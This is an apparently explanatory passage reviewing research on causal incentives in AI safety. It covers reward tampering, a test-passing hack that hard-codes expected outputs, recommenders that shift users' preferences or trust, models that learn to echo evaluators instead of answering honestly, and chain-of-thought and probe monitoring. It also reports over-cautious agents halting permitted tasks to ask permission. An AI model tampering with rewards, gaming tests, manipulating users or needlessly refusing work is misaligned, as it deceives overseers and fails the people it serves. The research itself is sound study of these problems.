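A related problem is reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the rule that calculates the reward, from tampering with the information that the rule receives, for example by blocking a camera. The paper describes design principles that together can prevent both kinds of tampering from being instrumental goals. One design evaluates future states with the present reward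 function, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting it.

| Design | Paths to the score that it cuts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Through later states and rewards | Hacks within one step; misleading the overseer |
| Path-specific objective | Through protected variables | Side effects on those variables; influence through other variables |
| Scoring with the present reward function | Through changes to the function | Tampering with the function's inputs |

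In the coding task, a simple one-step hack would be to write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. MONA does not prevent such hacks, and relies on them being easier for an overseer to spot than multi-step ones.

### Changing people without an incentive to do so

In an experiment from the work on path-specific objectives, removing a recommender's incentive to influence users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences but did not stop it. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earned a reward for each click, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive caused no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

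*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which every optimal policy changes people. A recommender is scored only on the user's immediate response. Clickbait gets the best response, but it makes the user lose trust in later recommendations. Because the score does not include those later recommendations, no path runs from the decision through the loss of trust to the score. The optimal policy therefore lowers the user's trust even though there is no instrumental control incentive on it.

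The example is a problem for any method that relies on short horizons, because a recommender that planned further ahead would avoid clickbait. But longer horizons can also lead to harm. In another of their examples, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. It loses 100 points the first time, because Bob objects, and gains 100 points each time after that, because he has become a believer. The total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist only if it plans at least three steps ahead. In both cases, MONA relies on the overseer, who would have to foresee the harm and withhold approval.

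Scoring a system by people's original preferences does not solve the problem either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition. A system has an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy changes how their preferences develop, compared with a policy of doing nothing. This covers the clickbait, but also a good teacher. When they prohibited all such influence, doing nothing was the only optimal policy left in most of their examples. The narrower definition is more useful for finding out what a system gains from, as long as nobody takes the absence of an incentive as proof of safety.

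### When training does not follow the incentive

In an auction game that the DeepMind researchers left out of their main results, the models did not learn to act on an incentive they had. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, up to set price limits. Each model had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so both would have gained by taking turns to win for a penny. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them this. The models tried several ways of coordinating, which raised their rewards, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the difficulty of training two models over long episodes.

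In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of one reward, so training encouraged a behaviour it should have discouraged. The model still acted much as before. They think it already had a strong tendency to avoid the behaviour, so it rarely tried it and had little chance to learn that the behaviour was rewarded.

A model may also pursue a hack that its current training does not reward, because it acquired a goal or habit before reinforcement learning began. An agent with a short horizon can stumble into a multi-step hack if the first step happens to earn an immediate reward. MONA's proof does not rule out either case.

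These experiments used models far weaker than those available at the end of 2026. As training gets better at finding optimal policies, incentives should predict behaviour more accurately, so a newer pair of models might well learn to share the auctions. The graphs would then be more informative, but any incentive the designers overlooked would also be more dangerous.

### From incentives to intentions

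An instrumental control incentive concerns what an optimal agent could gain by influencing a variable. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) ask instead why an agent chose its actual policy. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that same outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth £20,000 to him and the insurance pays £30,000. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have £50,000 by leaving the garage alone and only £30,000 by burning it, so he would have no reason to start the fire. He therefore intends to get the money. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, he would still gain £10,000 by starting the fire, so he does not intend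 to destroy the car.

More precisely, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and U the score. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

expected U under π ≤ expected U under π′ with Y fixed at the values it has under π,

and if this holds for no smaller set of outcomes. The last condition excludes side effects but allows for several reasons at once, as when somebody gives to charity partly to help people and partly for the tax deduction. The calculation uses the agent's own beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken.

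Ward and colleagues prove that, in a given graph, an agent can intend an outcome if and only if it can have an instrumental control incentive on that outcome. The graph therefore shows which outcomes the agent could intend, and the agent's policy determines which of these it does intend.

They also propose a test of behaviour, since an AI system's beliefs are hard to examine. The test is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. Under demanding assumptions, including that the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment, the test gives the same answer as the definition.

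They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end kept running there even when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, which the test counts as intending to get the coin.

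Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. This suggests that it had intended to get the user to seek help. When instructed to make the user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at the fruit until the user mentioned bananas, and kept hinting if the user mentioned apples instead.

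Another conversation exposed a weakness of the test. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating. A sentence in a prompt can convey other information besides fixing an outcome, so it is a much less clean intervention than moving a coin. The test was also tried in only a handful of single conversations, too few to establish what GPT-4 generally intended.

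### Diagrams in the prompt

Causal influence prompting uses the graphs to change an AI agent's behaviour rather than to predict it, by having the agent draw a diagram of its own task. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* reports results on 4,050 tests in which coding agents were asked to write or run harmful code. Agents using GPT-4o refused 18% of the requests under a basic prompt, 31% under a prompt that stressed safety, and 47% when they used diagrams. They carried out the harmful action in 70%, 54% and 42% of tests, respectively.

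The diagrams evidently made the agents more cautious, but the experiment did not test whether the diagrams correctly described the agents' incentives. Some of the improvement may come simply from making an agent think longer about consequences. In separate tests on mobile phones, the caution also led some agents to complete fewer harmless tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading text messages that the user had told them to search.

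## Do AI systems learn causes, and can an observer tell what they have learned?

To act on an incentive, a system has to learn what its actions cause. Language models learn mostly from text, which records what people saw and did, and observational records often fit several causal graphs equally well. A model trained on such records may therefore accurately predict what people do but still misjudge the effects of its own actions.

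### When a system treats its own actions as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe how this can happen to a sequence model, a system that predicts the next item in a sequence from the items before it. In one of their examples, an expert plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Ortega and colleagues gave a model these probabilities without revealing which machine was best. They then let it play in the expert's place by choosing what the expert would probably choose next. The graph is

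- Best machine → Choice
- Best machine → Payout ← Choice

If the expert chooses machine 3, that is evidence that machine 3 is the best, because the expert's choice depends on which machine is best. The model's own choice is an intervention, which removes the arrow from Best machine to Choice, so it provides no evidence about which machine is best. But an ordinary sequence model conditions on everything in the sequence, including its own choices.

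Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Beforehand, each machine had a probability of 0.2 of being the best.

- If the model treats its choice as an observation, machine 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the others 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is the best *rises* to 0.15 / 0.45, or about 0.33.
- If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, and the probability falls to 0.25 / 3.25, or about 0.08.

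After three losses in a row on machine 3, the two calculations give 0.67 and 0.01. Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. When they treated choices as observations, two of the three runs settled on a wrong machine, and one of these chose the same machine in 19 of the 20 rounds. When they treated choices as interventions, all three runs were mostly choosing the best machine by the end.

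In text, the hidden variable is what the writer knew. People who write that cheeseburgers are on the menu have usually seen the menu, so their sentence is evidence about it. A model that generates the same sentence hasn't seen the menu, but may still treat its own sentence as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that accepts a correction from cheeseburgers to tacos and then goes back to cheeseburgers. The error is small if the rest of the conversation reveals the hidden facts.

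The proposed remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done in the same position. Training then penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. The expert must be live, because a recording doesn't show what would have happened if the expert had acted as the model did. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, since the hidden facts may have been different there.

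Reinforcement learning avoids the error in principle, because it treats actions as choices rather than as data to learn from. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how developers now add reinforcement learning after the text-prediction stage. The argument therefore applies most directly to models trained only to predict text.

### What passive records can teach

An imitator avoids the problem if it can see everything that guided the expert. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a complete graphical condition for when copying recorded behaviour can match the expert's performance.

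Records of experiments can meet this requirement. An electrician with a panel of unlabelled switches might flip them one at a time, watch which lamp lights up, and then use the right switch. Everything the electrician knows about the wiring during the test is also in the record. A system that copies this procedure on a new panel learns the wiring from the lamps, even if no panel in its training data had the same wiring.

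*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that systems can learn causal strategies from passive data, particularly when the data include explanations, provided the systems can experiment after training. The researchers leave open whether the result would hold in practice without their simplifying assumptions. They also expect that systems that act during training will generally develop more robust strategies.

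Another advantage of text over a table of measurements is that people write about the experiments they have done. A report of a drug trial is only an observation for the reader, but it describes the effect of an intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out learning the effects of interventions from such reports, because it concerns observations of the variables themselves.

Tests such as Corr2Cause give a language model a list of independences and ask which causal claims follow. The IC algorithm can answer such questions mechanically, so a model could pass by carrying out the same steps. A high score would show that the model can reason about causes when given the independences, but not that it has learned what causes what in the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that language models had done well on other tests of causal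 reasoning by 2023, but researchers disagreed about whether this was real causal reasoning. Their theorem avoids this dispute because it depends only on a system's decisions.

### Reading a causal model from an agent's choices

An agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best one possible. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, for example by fixing its value or swapping yes and no. Hiding one of the agent's observations also counts. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has low regret under all local interventions and all random mixtures of them, its decisions determine a causal model of the variables that matter to its score, which is approximate in general and exact if the regret is zero.

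Suppose an AI system decides each morning whether a ferry should sail. The system scores 1 for sending the ferry out in calm weather, −1 for sending it into a storm and 0 for keeping it in harbour, so it should send the ferry out whenever the probability of a storm is below 0.5. The observer knows these scores but not what the system has learned about pressure, barometers and storms.

The observer hides the barometer from the system and announces a lottery. With probability q, somebody will force the air pressure to fall; otherwise, somebody will force the weather to stay calm. If falling pressure brings a storm with probability 0.9, the overall probability of a storm is 0.9q. An optimal system stops sailing when this reaches 0.5, at q = 0.56. The observer doesn't know the 0.9, but can work it out from the switch point as 0.5 / 0.56. Other lotteries reveal the rest of the model:

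| With probability q | Otherwise | Choice switches at | Implied probability of a storm in the first case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure forced to fall | Calm forced | q = 0.56 | 0.9 |
| Pressure kept steady | Storm forced | q = 0.56 | 0.1 |
| Nothing changed | Storm forced | q = 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Needle pushed down | Storm forced | q = 0.68 | 0.26 |

We can also use the first three rows to find the probability x that the pressure falls by itself. Since 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.26, x = 0.2. In the last row, pushing the needle makes no difference, so the system has not learned that barometers cause storms. A system that had learned the chain from barometer to pressure to storm would put the probability of a storm at 0.65 after the push and keep the ferry in harbour.

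If the system is not quite optimal, the answers become less precise. If its regret can be as high as 0.1, for example, it may switch anywhere between storm probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55. An observer who sees a switch at q = 0.56 can then conclude only that falling pressure brings a storm with probability between 0.81 and 0.99. In general, the error grows in proportion to the regret while the regret is small, and the observer may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove, conversely, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

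### How much does the theorem show?

Hardly any system could have low regret under every local intervention, so the theorem doesn't show that any existing system has learned a complete causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that systems which cope with fewer changes will still have learned some causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't establish how much.

It also assumes that the agent knows which intervention is in force. This assumption does not weaken the result, because coping with unknown interventions is harder and requires at least the same causal knowledge.

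Another assumption is that the decision affects the score directly, without changing any other variable that affects the score. This assumption suits a system that makes predictions, but not a robot or a recommender that changes its users' opinions. Richens and Everitt think they could remove this assumption, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites a partial extension from 2025 by Ceriscioli and Mohan.

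The observer must also know how the system is scored. If the ferry system lost 3 points instead of 1 for sailing into a storm, it would stop sailing at a storm probability of 0.25. The switch at q = 0.56 would then mean that falling pressure brings a storm with probability 0.45. The observer could discover the actual scoring by forcing storms directly, but would first have to work out that the score depends on storms. Levine notes that an observer cannot infer both a system's goal and its model of the world from its behaviour without further assumptions. Levine also lists as an open problem how many observations the method needs when the observer sees only samples of an agent's choices.

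Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the decisions determine a causal model. A giant table listing the best decision for every intervention would also determine one, though it contains nothing that looks like a graph. Somebody would have needed causal knowledge to fill in the table, but a system using it would only look up answers.

The theorem is more informative about training. Weather records fit both the true graph, in which pressure drives the barometer, and a false one in which the barometer drives the pressure. If a training method could guarantee good decisions under every intervention from these records alone, we could infer the right graph from those decisions. But the records don't contain that information, so no method can give that guarantee without further data or assumptions. Richens and Everitt therefore describe this kind of training as a hidden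 problem of causal discovery.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions change their surroundings. The observer varies the agent's goals instead of the environment, and each goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. The agent must achieve each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability.

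The observer again looks for points where the choice switches. Suppose a robot's jump succeeds 80% of the time, and the observer asks it to bet on 100 jumps, either that at most k will succeed or that more than k will. A competent robot changes its bet when k is about 80. More jumps would make the switch point more precise. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then

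|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06. If δ is 0.9, the agent may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but sequences of 1,001 sub-goals give about the same precision. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned a good deal about its environment if it does a tenth as well as the best possible agent on very long tasks.

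The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could therefore perform well without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

The theorem also excludes agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but it will choose that action whether its chance of success is 51% or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities.

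The proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The last condition fails if something in the environment can break permanently. The recovered model covers only the effects of the agent's own actions, so it may not show which features of the environment cause which others.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

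An observer can reconstruct a model in these ways only by watching the agent under many interventions or with many goals. Before releasing a system, developers may have seen it only in the conditions they trained it for. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study what developers can predict from such limited observations. They assume that the system chooses the decision with the highest expected score according to some causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in training.

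In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 0 helps 40% of patients and treatment 1 helps 60%. Developers want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Two causal models agree perfectly with everything seen in training but disagree about these patients:

| | Helped by treatment 0 | Helped by treatment 1 |
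|---|---|---|
| Training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed, under model A | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed, under model B | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model A would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and one with model B would choose treatment 0. An AI's behaviour in training does not show which model it has.

It does set limits, however. In training, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure in question. Treatment 1 helped all of them and treatment 0 helped half, which gives treatment 1 a 20-percentage-point advantage across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed, so their responses could raise or lower that advantage by up to 60 points. The advantage that the AI expects from treatment 1 therefore lies between −40 and +80 points, and developers can't rule out either choice. With 90% of patients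 at that blood pressure and the same success rates, the range would be +35 to +55 points, and developers could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues state exactly when developers can rule out a particular decision by an AI after an intervention that fixes some variables. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make. But if developers tell the AI only that a mechanism has changed, and not how, they can't rule out any decision, however much training data they have.

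The lower limit falls when the assumptions hold only approximately. If the AI's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the limit drops from −40 points to about −55. If the AI has learned a goal of its own that matches the intended one in at least 90% of the cases the developers count as healthy, the limit is −64. If its goal could be anything, the limit is −100, which rules out nothing.

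Some questions about an AI's causal model remain open even when its behaviour is predictable. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair from the AI's point of view if, according to its own model, the expected outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. An AI's behaviour in training cannot show whether its decisions are fair in this sense, because the question is counterfactual, as in the asbestos case.

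### Honest answers and acceptable ones

If behaviour reveals so little, developers might try asking the system what it has learned, but they would first have to train it to answer honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Korbinian Friedl, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, examines whether feedback on the system's answers can achieve this.

One example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the AI can often infer whether the sun was out. The developers can't see the sunshine either. They can reward the answer they think is right, but the graph has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

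Under one definition, an answer is honest if it gives the value that is most probable according to the AI's own causal model. An honest answer can be false. For example, a football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call may honestly give the wrong answer. An "evaluation simulator", by contrast, gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider right.

Suppose the developers assume that warm days are sunny and cool days cloudy, and that this assumption holds for every day in the training data. The honest agent and the simulator then give identical answers and receive full marks. On a cold, dry, still winter day, sunshine may be more likely than cloud given the measurements. The honest agent would answer "sunny", while the simulator would answer "cloudy", as the developers would.

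The impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions. If a training method does not favour any one of the agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the simulator instead of the honest agent. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two agents behave identically on all of it.

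Mistakes in the feedback can make a simulator score higher than an honest agent. If 5% of the training days are cold and sunny and the developers mark them as cloudy, an honest agent that recognises the sunshine scores 95% and the simulator scores 100%. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that when an evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally under all conditions is a simulator. This result relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so it also assumes that answers don't influence the variables they are about. The impossibility theorem holds without that assumption.

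The impossibility theorem is weaker than its name suggests, since it shows that training may produce a simulator, not that it is likely to. Real training methods favour some agents over others with the same score. They might favour an honest agent if reporting one's best guess is simpler than also modelling an evaluator, or a simulator if the evaluator's rule is simpler than the weather. The theorem doesn't settle which of these is more common.

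Developers can also make some hidden variables visible. For example, a sunshine recorder would let them check the reporter's answers on cold, clear days and reward only the honest agent. But this works only for cases they can check, and they most need an honest AI for the cases they can't. The theorem also assumes that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

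### Evidence from inside a model

The impossibility theorem covers training methods that depend only on behaviour, so evidence about a system's internal workings might distinguish the honest agent from the simulator. The easiest evidence to obtain is the text that many language models produce while reasoning. According to Levine, researchers relied on such text to investigate how AI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

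Researchers can also train a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal activity. If a probe detects sunshine inside the weather reporter, that would show that the network's activity contains the information, but not that the reporter uses it. The activity could have no effect on the report, just as the barometer carries information about storms without affecting them.

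Researchers can find out what a network has learned by intervening on it. Richens and Everitt describe a study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the training data, so the representation was a cause of the predictions. Unlike a patient, a network can process the same input twice, so researchers can change one thing and compare the two outcomes.

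To test the weather reporter, researchers could look for separate representations of the sunshine and of the evaluator's opinion, then change each and see which one alters the answer. Identifying these representations is difficult. A probe trained only on days when the evaluator is right might pick up either one, since the opinion matches the sunshine on all those days. Researchers would also need some days when the evaluator is wrong and they know the truth, or some other way to tell the representations apart.

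Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or probes can objectively measure whether a system is pursuing a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food. Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions, for example by offering the mouse bread, but there are always finer distinctions to draw. A probe trained on examples of goal-directed systems depends on its designers' decisions about what counts as a goal. The objection is less serious when researchers have a specific question, such as whether the reporter's answer depends on the sunshine or on the evaluator's opinion, because they only need to distinguish those two possibilities.
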